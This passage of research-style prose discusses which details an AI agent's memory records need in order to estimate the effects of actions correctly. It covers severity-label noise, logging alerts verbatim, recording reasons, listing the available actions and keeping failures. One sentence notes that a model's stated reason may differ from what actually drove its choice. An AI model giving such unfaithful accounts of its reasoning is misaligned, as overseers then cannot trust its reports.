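If one severity label in ten is wrong, the worse action still appears better. The agent restarted in 450 mild incidents and 50 severe ones, so 45 of the mild incidents would be labelled severe, along with 45 of the severe ones. Half of the restarts labelled "severe" would then come from mild incidents, raising their apparent success rate from 20% to 55%.

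Storing the alert exactly as the agent saw it is therefore safer than having a person or language model summarise it afterwards. Adjusting for the alert is enough if the agent judged severity from the alert alone.

A written reason for a choice can show which part of a long prompt mattered. If a phone call influenced a human demonstrator's choice, the written reason may be the only record of that call. But a model's stated reason may differ from what determined its choice, a problem that logged choice probabilities don't have.

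A list of the actions available in each episode shows which episodes can be fairly compared. For example, if a server had no earlier version to return to, the agent's decision to restart it isn't evidence that restarting was better than rolling back, so that incident should be left out when comparing the two. The list doesn't show what a rejected action would have achieved, however.

Deleting failures would make even a perfect severity label useless, because the adjusted success rate of both actions would be 100%. The adjustment needs only eight numbers, which are the counts of successes and failures for each action at each severity. Because agents tend to copy the bad outputs they retrieve, a developer could keep those counts but show the agent only good examples.

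Researchers have tested parts of this record separately. MemHarness succeeded less often when its records omitted the original situation, and ReasoningBank succeeded more often when its records included failures. Lampinen and colleagues found that including explanations in training data or prompts improved generalization. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Srivastava compared memories with and without the agent's reasons or the alternatives it rejected. None of these tests measured whether fuller records lead an agent to estimate the effects of its actions correctly.
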